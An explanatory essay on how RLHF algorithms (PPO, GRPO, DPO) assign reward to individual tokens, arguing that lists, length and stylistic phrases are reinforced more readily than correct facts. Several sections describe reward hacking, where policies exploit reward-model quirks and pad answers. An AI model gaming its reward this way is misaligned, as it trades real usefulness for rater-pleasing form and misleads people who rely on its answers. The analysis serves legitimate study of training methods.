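# Token-level credit assignment and the learning of surface features that please raters

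## How human ratings become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers, a second model learns to score answers by predicting which ones people would choose, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats RLHF as the part of post-training that mostly shapes style and manner. Post-training is the work developers do on a model after it has learned to predict text from the web. Each human judgement covers a whole answer, but the algorithm has to change the probabilities of individual words. Deciding how much each word contributed to the judgement is called credit assignment, and the difficulty of doing it is one suspected reason why models trained this way drift towards long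 answers, lists and a confident tone.

Lambert uses the question "How can I improve my sleep quality?" to show differences in format. One answer, in the style of an early language model, is a single 24-word sentence that recommends a regular bedtime, no caffeine late in the day and a quiet, dark bedroom. The other runs to roughly 110 words, with a title, a stated goal, a numbered list for tonight, a bulleted list for every day, a one-line rule and a closing remark about seeing a clinician. The short answer contains no errors, and the longer one gives much the same core advice, with a few additions such as morning light.

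Lambert doesn't report which of these two answers was preferred, but suppose a rater sees both and picks the bulleted one. She may have valued the tip about morning light, or the lists may have just made the answer look like more work went into it. Either way, the dataset stores the same entry, a win for the bulleted answer.

### Tokens, the policy and imitation

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and everything written so far, and the software draws one. In reinforcement learning, a rule that gives probabilities to possible actions is called a policy. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) states the usual view, in which the language model is the policy and a person assesses the response it generates. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities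 of its tokens, so the logarithm of that probability is a sum with one term per token. Training uses this sum to pass a score for the whole answer to its tokens.

After pretraining, a model only continues text. Lambert notes that it might follow the question "What is the capital of France?" with a question about the capital of Germany. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to answer instead. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and training raises the probability of each token in those answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues set out the classic three-step recipe in the OpenAI paper *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They used about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning and hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations and compare outputs.

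Training on demonstrations doesn't require working out which tokens deserve credit, because a person offered the whole text as something to copy. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) represents this by giving every token of a demonstration the same weight, 1. However, a demonstration shows only one acceptable answer, without indicating which answers are better or worse. Comparisons provide that information, including examples of what to avoid.

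### From choices to a score

Ouyang and colleagues asked their labellers to rank four to nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred answer and a less preferred one. Developers train a reward model on such pairs. They take a language model, usually one that has already had supervised fine-tuning, and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number for a prompt and a complete answer.

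The Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of analysing paired comparisons, connects those numbers to the choices. It assumes that each item has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect the strengths with some noise. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to one question, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the reward model gives the bulleted sleep answer 1.5 and the short one 0.5, the gap is 1, and the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that a rater picks the bulleted answer. A gap of 0 would give 0.5, and a gap of 3 would give 0.95. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model assigned to the rater's actual choice. The loss is 0.31 if she picked the bulleted answer and 1.31 if she picked the short one, and the correction to the scores is larger in the second case. Either way, the update raises the winner's score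 relative to the loser's.

This formula depends only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score changes no probability, so a score of 1.5 means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged 0.

The loss also doesn't include the rater's reason for the choice. A reward model can reduce it by using any property that tends to distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones, whether that property is accuracy, a useful extra tip or the number of bullets. The choices are noisy. In the OpenAI project, two labellers agreed 72.6 percent of the time. Reward models were 72.4 percent accurate at predicting the choices of the labellers who had supplied their training data, and 69.6 percent accurate for other labellers. Some of that error comes from disagreement among people, which no reward model could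 remove, but with this much error a score could still depend a good deal on something other than what the raters cared about.

Developers now use language models to make some of the comparisons, and the training calculation is the same as for human comparisons. Lambert reports that the two work about equally well in academic experiments, while the leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

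### The objective and its brake

The last step of the recipe trains the policy against the reward model. Write x for the question, y for the answer, π for the policy and π₀ for the model as it stood before this step, normally the one that supervised fine-tuning produced. Training then tries to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average score of the policy's own answers. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. In practice, the software subtracts each sampled token's log probability under the starting model from its log probability under the policy, then adds up these differences over the answer. The coefficient β determines how much the divergence counts against the score.

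The standard runs in *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used a β of 0.04. If the policy makes each token of a 100-token answer 28 percent more probable than it was under the starting model, the log-ratios sum to about 25. The penalty is then about one point of reward, which is the gap between the two sleep answers in the example above.

Ouyang and colleagues added this penalty to limit over-optimisation, which is optimising the policy so hard against the reward model that the scores are no longer a good guide to quality. According to Lambert, when a run goes wrong, the policy may produce repeated text, sudden switches of language or strings of special characters. The penalty is well suited to preventing this, since it becomes very large when the policy favours text that the starting model considered almost impossible. It is probably less suited to preventing padding, because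 a tidy list or an extra paragraph of caveats is ordinary text for the starting model and adds little to the penalty. Lambert notes that many newer training runs on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, omit the penalty.

### One number, hundreds of choices

The policy gradient is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to increase the objective. Leaving the penalty aside, the objective is the expected reward, which is the sum over all possible answers of each answer's probability times its score. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the gradient of the expected reward is the average, over answers sampled from the policy, of the score times the gradient of the answer's log-probability. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the score multiplies the gradient of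 every token's log-probability.

Raw scores make a poor multiplier. If all the answers to a question happened to score between 5 and 6, the rule would push up the tokens of every answer it sampled, good or bad, and only the slight differences in strength would carry information. The remedy is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the score to be expected. What remains is the advantage: how much better than expected an outcome was. The basic rule is then

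∇J = E[ Σₜ Aₜ · ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

Here J is the expected reward, yₜ is the token at position t, and Aₜ is its advantage. The update raises the log-probability of each sampled token in proportion to its advantage, and lowers it where the advantage is negative. Subtracting the baseline makes the updates much less erratic. It does not bias them, as Wang and colleagues show. The probabilities of all possible next tokens must sum to 1, so a term that is the same whichever token is sampled adds zero to the update on average.

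Suppose the policy's answers to the sleep question score 0.9 on average. A bulleted answer that scores 1.5 has an advantage of +0.6, and a one-sentence answer that scores 0.5 has an advantage of −0.4. In the simplest form of the rule, every token of the bulleted answer gets +0.6, including the words about morning light, the "1." that opens the numbered list, the title, and the commas. Every token of the short answer gets −0.4, including those that give good advice about caffeine.

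The credit assignment problem arises here because a single score follows what may be hundreds of token choices. Lambert's introductory example of reinforcement learning is a thermostat that earns a point at every moment when the room is within two degrees of its target, so feedback comes soon after each decision to switch the heater on or off. In the setup of Ouyang and colleagues, the policy writes its whole answer, the reward model scores it, and the episode ends. Apart from the KL penalty, no token before the last one receives its own reward.

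In training on human ratings, the only reward comes after all the tokens, so any of them might have caused it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward can arrive between actions, which rules out the later actions as its cause.

The rule works on average, which is why people use it. A token that makes no difference to the score will appear about equally often in high-scoring and low-scoring answers, so over enough rollouts (complete answers sampled during training) the upward and downward pushes on its probability roughly cancel. A token associated with higher scores keeps becoming more likely. But this process only filters out tokens that are unrelated to the score. If bullets raise the score, the rule will reinforce them whether or not they help the reader.

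PPO trains a second network to estimate Aₜ for each token, while GRPO gives every token in an answer the same Aₜ. DPO trains the model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

### Surface features and reward hacking

A surface feature is a property of an answer that a writer can change without changing what the answer claims. The usual examples are length, list formatting and tone. Breaking the one-sentence sleep answer into three bullets under a heading is a surface change. Adding the advice about morning light changes what the answer claims, although it also makes the answer longer. The bulleted answer in the example combines both kinds of change, as most real answers do, and this is a large part of why the subject is hard to study.

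Surface features can still have value. Lambert argues that style and format affect how well people take in information, and he gives a second pair of answers as an example, written for a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. Both answers tell the user to practise and get some rest, but one is brusque and the other is warm, and a person might reasonably want the warm one.

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without the improvement that the reward was meant to track. It is always possible because a reward model only approximates people's judgement. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Anthropic researchers observed it. They split a set of preference data in half, trained one reward model on each half, and then trained a policy against only one of the two. At first the policy's scores rose on both. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on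 the reward model used in training no longer carried over to the other, because the policy had begun to exploit quirks of the first. This check cannot detect a bias that both reward models share. If raters in both halves of the data favoured long answers, both reward models would have learned to score long answers higher, and they would still agree.

Ouyang and colleagues listed "long hedging answers to simple questions" among the remaining faults of their trained models, but not every long answer is a fault. Singhal and colleagues, whose paper is mostly about how strongly training rewards length, grant that length can be legitimate to optimise because a longer answer may be more informative.

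Two of their examples compare answers from the same question-answering setting before and after reinforcement learning. One question asks which of four mixtures a strong magnet will separate. Before training, the model chose paper cups and plastic cups. Afterwards, it correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, but added a long paragraph in which some of the physics is wrong. The other question asks why adults do not roll out of bed. The earlier answer was one sentence about muscle memory. The later one is several times as long, guesses at discomfort, safety and medical conditions, and concludes that it is mostly a matter of choice and comfort. Both answers became much longer, but only the magnet answer clearly improved, and the improvement was in its first few words.

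## How each token receives its share of the reward

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) point out in *From r to Q* that the reward model in standard RLHF scores an answer as a single action, while the training algorithm optimises it token by token. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) handle this mismatch differently, and the choice of algorithm affects how a surface feature such as a list marker receives credit.

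### PPO: forecasting the score of a half-written answer

PPO first lays the reward out along the answer. The reward model's score goes to the last token, and every token pays a share of the KL penalty. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, slightly simplified, the reward at position t is

rₜ = (the score, if t is the last position) − β · log[ π(yₜ) / π₀(yₜ) ]

In the earlier example, where the penalty took about one point from a 100-token answer, each token's share is about 0.01. A token that is now less probable than under the starting model receives a small bonus, but the average penalty over the policy's own samples is never negative. Longer answers therefore tend to receive a larger total penalty. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) raises the concern that this could keep a model from learning to reason at length. In training on human ratings, the same penalty slightly discourages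 long answers.

PPO trains a second network, called the critic or value function, to give the earlier tokens a share of the score. The critic reads the question and the tokens written so far and predicts the total reward still to come. Vₜ is its prediction just before token t. After each rollout, PPO adds up the rewards from token t onward and adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between Vₜ and that sum.

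Ouyang and colleagues started their critic as a copy of the reward model, which *OpenRLHF* (2024), a paper on an open-source training framework, calls a stable starting point. The copy is easy to make because the software can apply the reward model's final scoring layer after every token, not just at the end. Ouyang and colleagues used only 6-billion-parameter reward models, partly because training at 175 billion parameters could be unstable, which made a model of that size less suitable as a critic.

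PPO works out credit from the way the forecast changes as the answer grows:

δₜ = rₜ + γ · Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

After the last token there is nothing left to forecast, so V is 0 there. If the forecast stood at 0.3 before a token and at 0.7 after it, then δ for that token is 0.4 (with γ at 1 and no KL cost). Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, combined these changes into one formula. They developed it for simulated robots learning to walk, and PPO-based RLHF uses it unchanged:

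Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ) · δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² · δₜ₊₂ + …

A token's advantage is thus the change in the forecast at its own position plus a shrinking share of all the later changes.

Both γ and λ lie between 0 and 1, and lowering either reduces noise at the risk of bias. γ discounts later rewards. When it is below 1, effects more than about 1/(1 − γ) steps away count for little, which biases the update however good the critic is. At γ = 0.99, the score at the end of a 500-token answer would count at the first token for less than 1 percent of its value. Rafailov and colleagues note that RLHF typically uses no discount, which means setting γ to 1.

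λ controls how heavily the update relies on the critic. At λ = 0 the advantage is δₜ alone, so any error in the forecasts goes straight into the update. At λ = 1 the forecasts in the middle cancel, leaving the reward that actually followed minus Vₜ. A bad critic can't bias that, but the advantage now carries the noise of everything the policy wrote afterwards. Schulman and colleagues consider bias the more harmful of the two, because more samples average out noise but do nothing about bias.

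Consider a toy answer to the sleep question, "Try • earlier bedtimes", which we count as four tokens, the second of which opens a list. The reward model gives the answer a score of 1. We omit the KL penalty and set γ to 1.

| Token | Critic's forecast before it | Advantage at λ = 0 | Advantage at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| • | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| earlier | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
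| bedtimes | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

At λ = 0, the bullet gets an advantage of 0.4, half of the 0.8 by which the answer's reward exceeded the opening forecast. At λ = 1, "Try" gets the largest advantage because the forecast was lowest at that point. The bullet's effect is then visible only in the drop in advantage from 0.7 at the bullet to 0.3 at the next token.

At λ = 0.95 the advantages are 0.74, 0.68, 0.29 and 0.20, which is close to the λ = 1 column because the answer is short. But in an answer of several hundred tokens, a change in the critic's forecast 100 tokens later counts for less than 1 percent of its full weight, so a token's credit depends mainly on how the forecast changes over the next few dozen tokens.

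PPO also limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the policy. It uses each batch for several updates, but stops raising or lowering a token's probability once it has risen or fallen by typically 20 percent since the policy wrote the rollout. This slows every change, but large changes can still build up over many batches. At 20 percent per batch, a token with a probability of 1 percent would pass 50 percent after 22 batches.

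### GRPO: one advantage for the whole answer

The critic is expensive. Wang and colleagues count four models that PPO has to hold in memory at once: the policy, the starting model, the reward model and the critic. GRPO, which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, drops the critic. The policy writes a group of answers to each question, and the group's mean score serves as the baseline. If that mean is 0.4, the four-token answer has an advantage of 0.6, and so does each of its tokens. (The mean comes from a handful of rollouts, so it need not match the critic's opening forecast of 0.2.)

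Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive GRPO as a special case of REINFORCE, a policy-gradient algorithm from 1992 that multiplies every token's gradient by the reward that follows it. They state the uniform credit as a theorem. If the reward comes only at the end, γ is 1, and one group mean serves as the baseline at every position, then for rollout i in a group of R

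Aᵢ(t) = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + r_R) / R, for every position t

With no earlier rewards and no discount, the reward that follows any position is the final score rᵢ. The baseline is also the same at every position, so the difference between them cannot depend on t. Mishra and colleagues attribute this result to the late reward in their abstract, but the shared baseline is just as necessary. The λ = 1 column above has the same late reward and still gives four different advantages, because the critic's forecast changes from one position to the next.

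GRPO assigns credit between rollouts but does not distinguish between tokens within a rollout. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so if every answer scores the same, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. This happens often when a program marks mathematics answers right or wrong. Exact ties should be rare with a reward model because its scores are finely graded, and even a very small preference in those scores will give some equally good answers positive advantages and others negative ones.

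The usual form of GRPO makes this worse by also dividing each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *IAPO*). It divides each answer's loss by its length too, which has separate effects. Suppose the policy writes four equally good answers about sleep, two of them with bullets, and the reward model gives 1.02 to the bulleted answers and 1.00 to the plain ones. The mean is 1.01 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the bulleted answers get an advantage of +1 and the plain ones −1, and the update is the same as if the scores had been 2 and 0.

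Liu and Chen (2026), in *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO*, illustrate uniform credit with two answers that differ only in the last token. Only one ends correctly, so the eight tokens they share receive a positive advantage in that answer and a negative one in the other. Liu and Chen stress that this is noise, not bias, because the rule is still right on average. If these two answers made up the whole group, the updates from the shared tokens would cancel in the first step, and all the learning would come from the last token. But real rollouts usually diverge much earlier, and after that the same word appears in different contexts, so little cancels exactly.

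The noise can do damage before it averages out. GRPO inherits PPO's clipping, which doesn't limit how strongly an update can penalize a token that has become more probable since the rollout. A good token in a low-scoring answer can therefore be penalized very heavily. Liu and Chen trained small Qwen3 models on mathematics with and without extra limits on these penalties. Before training, the smaller model solved 53.3 percent of competition problems at least once in 64 attempts. That share fell to 49.7 percent after training with ordinary GRPO, but rose to 55.3 percent with the extra limits. The experiment rewarded correct answers, so its results are evidence about noisy credit but not about raters' taste.

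Uniform credit may also favour learning whole templates. Mishra and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems and measured how many independent directions the gradients from a group of rollouts took. The effective number was about two, whether the group had two, four or eight rollouts. Roughly, each update moved the policy towards the better answers and away from the worse ones, taken as wholes. Mishra and colleagues suggest that this reinforces successful answers as units. If so, the model would learn surface features such as the format of a good answer along with its content. However, they measured the gradients of only one model and did not check for templates.

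### DPO: a reward inside the probabilities

Because DPO trains directly on stored preference pairs, it needs no critic and no fresh rollouts. It rests on a known solution to the KL-penalised objective from the previous section. The best possible policy gives each answer its probability under the starting model times e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

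r(x, y) = β · log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] + a term that depends only on the question

That extra term cancels when two answers to the same question are compared. DPO can therefore use the log-ratios in the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the reward model's scores, and train the policy itself to predict the raters' choices.

DPO doesn't compute an advantage, but it still gives each token a weight, and Wang and colleagues show that this weight is constant within an answer. At the start of training both log-ratios are 0, so with β at 0.1, every token of the preferred answer gets a weight of +0.05 and every token of the rejected one gets −0.05. The weights shrink as the model learns to rank the pair correctly. Because all the tokens in an answer share one weight, DPO, like GRPO, can single out a list marker only by comparing many answers.

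What the model ends up with is not uniform, however. An answer's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, so a trained DPO model implicitly assigns each token a reward of

β · log[ π(yₜ) / π₀(yₜ) ]

Rafailov and colleagues show that, for the ideal policy, this number equals the token's own reward plus the change in expected future reward from before the token to after it. PPO's δ has the same form. They also prove that such log-ratios can represent any token-by-token reward, up to differences that leave the preferences and the best policy unchanged. But they acknowledge that how close a trained model comes to the true reward depends on the training data.

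To check whether credit goes to sensible tokens, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, somebody was offered $38,000 for an entry-level job. The researchers took a correct summary, changed the offer to $250,000 and the job to a management position, and compared the implicit rewards. The rewards differed at the altered words and were similar elsewhere. This is encouraging, but the researchers rightly call it a qualitative result. It also covers only factual errors, so a model could pass this test and still give too much credit to a bullet or a polite opening.

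Another experiment by Rafailov and colleagues hints at a problem with length, a surface feature. They used beam search, which keeps several partial answers going and extends the most probable ones. They argue that doing this with a DPO-trained model amounts to searching for answers with a high implicit reward. With GPT-4 as the judge, five beams improved the summaries' win rate by 10 to 15 percent. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and won less often, even though GPT-4 is known to favour length. They interpret the growth in length as a sign of over-optimisation.

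Implicit rewards also depend more on exact wording than a separate reward model's scores do. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both kinds from the same six language models on the same preference data. The implicit reward models were less accurate when the test answers were paraphrased or translated, but did as well or better when the topic changed to mathematics or code. Razin and colleagues argue that raising an implicit reward means raising the probability of particular tokens, which may not raise the reward of an answer that makes the same point in other words, and may even lower it. A separate reward model scores the network's internal representation of an answer, which similar answers tend to share.

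The study also tested a rival explanation, that implicit reward models do worse because they have to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. That explanation looks wrong, because on a graph puzzle the implicit models picked the correct solution out of a pair 99.3 percent of the time but could not write a single correct one. However, the cues in this study are particular words, which is different from a preference for lists or length, since a list is still a list after translation.

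Comparing finished PPO and DPO models provides little evidence about credit assignment. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained 13-billion-parameter models with each method on five datasets. The PPO models scored 0.7 points higher on average, with gains in coding and safety and a loss in truthfulness. Credit assignment could explain the gap, but so could the training data, since PPO learns from the policy's own fresh answers and DPO learns from stored ones. The paper's wider comparison of 14 datasets, all with DPO, is more relevant to this subject. The best models gained more than 8 points in instruction following and truthfulness over the starting model, while scores for factual knowledge barely changed. Ivison and colleagues conclude that training on these datasets teaches chat skills and style better than new facts.

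### How a list marker comes to stand out

If a reward model scores lists too highly, PPO and GRPO will both train the policy to write more of them. Using a critic's prediction as the baseline instead of the group mean changes how quickly the list marker's credit becomes distinguishable from that of the tokens around it, but not the average direction of the update.

With a critic, this can happen within a single rollout. The critic learns to predict the reward model's score, and a good critic's predictions include the excess score for bullets. Its forecast jumps when the bullet appears, from 0.3 to 0.7 in the example, and at low λ that jump is the bullet's advantage. A critic that began as a copy of the reward model might react this way from the start, although the reward model was trained only on finished answers and its score for a two-word fragment could be unreliable. *From Reasoning to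 Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, notes that researchers still debate how good these token-level forecasts are. A critic can also add errors. If it predicts a higher score for lists than the reward model gives, then at λ below 1 the bullet gets undeserved credit, and later tokens are penalized when the forecast comes back down.

Under uniform credit, the bullet's 0.6 in this one rollout can't show whether the bullet raised the score, because "earlier" got 0.6 as well. The bullet's effect shows up only over many rollouts. Suppose that after "Try" the policy opens a list one time in five, and that answers with a list score 0.7 on average and answers without one 0.2. (The overall average is then 0.3, which matches the critic's forecast.) Suppose also that scores vary for other reasons, with a standard deviation of 1. After ten rollouts, two with a list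 and eight without, the list answers would still average lower by chance about one time in four. After 100 rollouts, the gap of 0.5 is twice its standard error, and from then on the bullet's probability will rise fairly reliably. Ouyang and colleagues had about 31,000 prompts for this stage, so a feature that appears in answers to many kinds of question would pass that point early in training.

Zhang describes a test that would directly measure what a token caused, which neither a critic's forecast nor a comparison of rollouts does. The researcher returns to the same half-written answer, replaces the original token with a different one, lets the policy finish both versions many times, and compares the average scores. In the example, the researcher would keep "Try", continue with or without the bullet, and should find the gap of 0.5. But this gap is in the reward model's score, so if the reward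 model scores lists too highly, the result will still support the credit given to the bullet.

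## Why surface features give a clearer learning signal than correct content

In the example above, a list that raised the score by half a point stood out from chance after about 100 rollouts. Another feature might need ten rollouts or ten thousand, depending on how much it changes the score, how often the policy tries it, and how many questions give it a chance to appear. A correct fact may well change the score more than a list does, but lists, greetings and closing summaries fit almost any question, and the policy already writes them fairly often. A particular fact helps with one question, and the policy may rarely state it correctly.

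### The expected update to one choice

At a given point in an answer, the policy either opens a list or continues in prose. The network computes the probability p of opening a list from a raw number z, called the logit, using p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Training changes z in proportion to the advantage times the gradient, with respect to z, of the log-probability of the option the policy chose. *RLHF* (2025), a survey of the field, calls this gradient by its statistical name, the score function, which is unrelated to the reward model's scores. It equals 1 − p when the policy opens a list and −p when it doesn't.

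Write R₁ for the mean reward of answers with the list and R₀ for the mean reward of answers without it. A fraction p of the rollouts have the list, so the average update to z is

p · (1 − p) · R₁ + (1 − p) · (−p) · R₀ = p(1 − p) · D, where D = R₁ − R₀

D is how much opening a list raises the reward model's score. Subtracting a baseline doesn't change D, because it lowers R₁ and R₀ by the same amount. The factor p(1 − p) peaks at 0.25, when p is one half, and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1, because a policy that always or never opens a list produces no contrasting responses to compare.

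*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) proves a more general result about training a model to avoid harmful output. The gradient at any position equals the covariance between the score function and the expected harm given the token at that position. If we replace harm with reward and allow only two possible tokens, the covariance is p(1 − p) · D.

Developers rely on the same factor when they pick training problems. In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained models on reasoning problems with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They sampled eight answers to each problem, kept the problems the model solved one to seven times, and preferred those it solved about half the time, because these give the strongest gradient. Here the feature is correctness, so D is exactly 1 and the expected update is p(1 − p).

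### Signal against noise

In any single rollout, the reward also depends on everything else in the answer: the advice, the wording, the mistakes. Let σ be the standard deviation of the reward due to these other causes. The update from one rollout then varies with a standard deviation of about √(p(1 − p)) · σ. Over N independent rollouts, the expected updates add up to N · p(1 − p) · D, while the random parts partly cancel and grow only with the square root of N. Dividing one by the other gives

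signal-to-noise ratio ≈ √(N · p(1 − p)) · D / σ

With the previous section's numbers for the list, the formula gives a ratio of 2 after 100 rollouts, which agrees with the gap of two standard errors found there.

Suppose one batch contains 512 rollouts, eight answers to each of 64 questions. These sizes are realistic. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO with groups of eight and a batch size of 64. The values of p and D in the table are invented for illustration, and σ is 1.

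| Choice | p | D | Rollouts in the batch where it applies | Expected update per rollout | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a list | 0.30 | 0.2 | 512 | 0.042 | 2.1 |
| Stating one correct fact | 0.02 | 0.5 | 8 | 0.010 | 0.2 |
| Checking a calculation before giving the result | 0.05 | 0.4 | 256 | 0.019 | 1.4 |

The fact is worth two and a half times as much as the list, but its ratio is only about a tenth of the list's. Most of the gap arises because the list applies to 64 times as many rollouts. Since the ratio grows with the square root of N, this makes the list's ratio 8 times larger. The list's higher starting probability contributes another factor of 3.3, while the fact's greater worth narrows the gap by a factor of 2.5.

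With a ratio of 2.1, about 49 batches in 50 push the list in the direction the reward favours. The formula is only rough for the fact, because eight rollouts are too few to give reliable averages, but counting the cases directly gives a similar impression. In about 85 percent of groups, none of the eight answers contains the fact, so its logit doesn't move under GRPO, because the advantages in a group sum to zero. When exactly one answer contains the fact, that answer still scores below the average of the other seven about one time in three, and training then makes the fact less likely.

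The next batch also adds another 512 rollouts for the list. Over 100 batches, the list's ratio would rise to about 21 if p stayed at 0.3. For the fact, even a ratio of 2.1 would require about 880 rollouts of its one question. Sampling that many for each of the 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used would take about 27 million answers.

### How far the idealisations matter

The calculation assumes that all questions share one logit for opening a list and that each fact has its own logit. A real network instead computes every logit from the context, using the same weights for all contexts. Learning to open a list after one question therefore affects its response to another only to the extent that it processes the two questions similarly.

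The calculation also treats the 512 rollouts as independent samples of one constant effect, but a list probably raises the score of an answer about recipes and lowers it for a letter of condolence. Suppose D still averages 0.2 but varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.5, so that a list lowers the score on about a third of them. The ratio for the batch then falls from 2.1 to about 1.7, but the list still gives a clearer signal than the fact.

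The assumption that facts don't transfer matters more. Learning the boiling point of ethanol does little to help answer a question about the Treaty of Utrecht, but good answers also depend on habits, which do transfer. With the invented numbers in the table, the habit of checking a calculation before giving the result has a ratio of 1.4, much closer to the list's than to the fact's. The formula therefore favours anything that recurs across questions and already has a moderate probability, whether it is surface or content. Surface features benefit more because nearly all of them recur, while much of what makes an answer correct does not.

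Li and colleagues point out that the policy can be highly uncertain about stylistic tokens that have little effect on whether the answer is correct. They raise this as an objection to methods that give uncertain tokens extra credit. It also means that p(1 − p) is often large for stylistic choices, so if a reward model rewards style, the policy is already sampling the alternatives.

The noise in a real run is probably greater than σ, because updates from other tokens pass through the same weights. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) argues that with a single reward at the end, the expected squared size of an answer's gradient grows at least in proportion to the answer's length. The argument assumes that the advantages within an answer share a sign and that the gradients at different positions don't tend to cancel. If both assumptions hold, a 500-token answer contributes a gradient at least 2.2 times as large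 as a 100-token answer with a similar advantage, and most of that gradient is unrelated to any one choice. This extra noise affects both lists and facts, but it more easily obscures the signal from a feature with a ratio of only 0.2.

### Own signal and borrowed credit

A phrase with no effect on the reward has a D of zero, so it gains nothing on average, however often the policy writes it. The clearer signal for surface features therefore does not mean that uniform credit favours them unfairly.

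A token's advantage has two parts. The token's own signal is the change in expected reward from choosing it. With the numbers above, this is (1 − p) · D, or +0.14, for opening a list and −p · D, or −0.06, for continuing in prose. The rest is borrowed credit, which is due to other tokens. If a bulleted answer has an advantage of +1, 0.14 of the list marker's advantage comes from its own effect and 0.86 is borrowed credit from the good advice, the absence of mistakes and luck.

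Borrowed credit averages to zero over many rollouts because, given the text so far, the policy chooses at random between the list and prose, so nothing earlier in the answer can systematically favour either one. Any later effects of the choice are part of the token's own signal. If opening a list leads the policy to cover more points, the marker gets credit for those points too. D therefore includes the value of everything the token leads to, which is one reason a single marker can noticeably affect the score.

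Li and colleagues attribute part of the gradient noise in GRPO to what they call reward aliasing, which appears to be the same problem. As a control, they multiplied each token's advantage by a random number between 0 and 1, so that credit varied within an answer but carried no information about which tokens mattered. On five mathematics benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 51.1 with the random weights and 51.3 with ordinary GRPO. A version specialised in mathematics scored 56.8 with the random weights and 57.3 without them, and a smaller model scored 47.8 either way.

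This is roughly what the formula predicts. Random weights leave the average direction of the update unchanged and lower the signal-to-noise ratio by only about 13 percent, a drop that could easily go unnoticed in a benchmark average. The result is weaker evidence on whether well-chosen weights would help. It also doesn't involve raters' taste, because the reward in these experiments checked the final answer.

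The formula also takes D as given, whether it comes from the raters' taste or from an error in the reward model. Even when the ratio is low, a positive D raises the probability of a correct fact on average. But a developer who stops training after a few hundred batches will get a policy that has learned the list and may not have learned the fact. Experiments are needed to determine when such features become exploits in a run.

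### Which tokens change in training

If the argument is right, training on ratings should change recurring stylistic choices more than particular facts. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Lin, Ravichander and colleagues introduced a simple way to look for such changes. They had a chat model answer a question, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model, which had only been pretrained, the same question and partial answer, and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's token. The token counts as unshifted if the base model also ranked it first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower.

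Over 1,000 examples, 77.7 percent of the tokens were unshifted, and 92.2 percent were among the base model's top three choices. Across three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, 5 to 7 percent of tokens were shifted. Many of the shifted tokens were stylistic, such as "However", "Thank", the "Here" of "Here are some", the "1" that opens a numbered list, and the start of "Remember" before a closing reminder. Words of apology and refusal were also common. In an answer about a dog breed, the tokens for the name "Chihuahua" and the dog's size and weight were unshifted, so the base model would produce these facts when given the opening "Thank you for asking! The".

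Two of the three chat models had only had supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward, so the signal-to-noise ratio of a policy gradient cannot explain their shift towards style. A simpler explanation is that the demonstrations were written in an assistant's style, which the base model didn't use by default, while it had already learned most of the facts in them.

The study is still useful evidence about the policy that reinforcement learning starts from. Lin and colleagues got a base model to write in an assistant's style without any training, by putting three restyled examples and some instructions in its prompt. On their own evaluation, the results matched or beat some fine-tuned models. A pretrained model can produce this style with little prompting, and supervised fine-tuning makes it common. By the time the reward model begins to score rollouts, the policy probably uses lists and closing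 reminders often enough for p(1 − p) to be sizeable.

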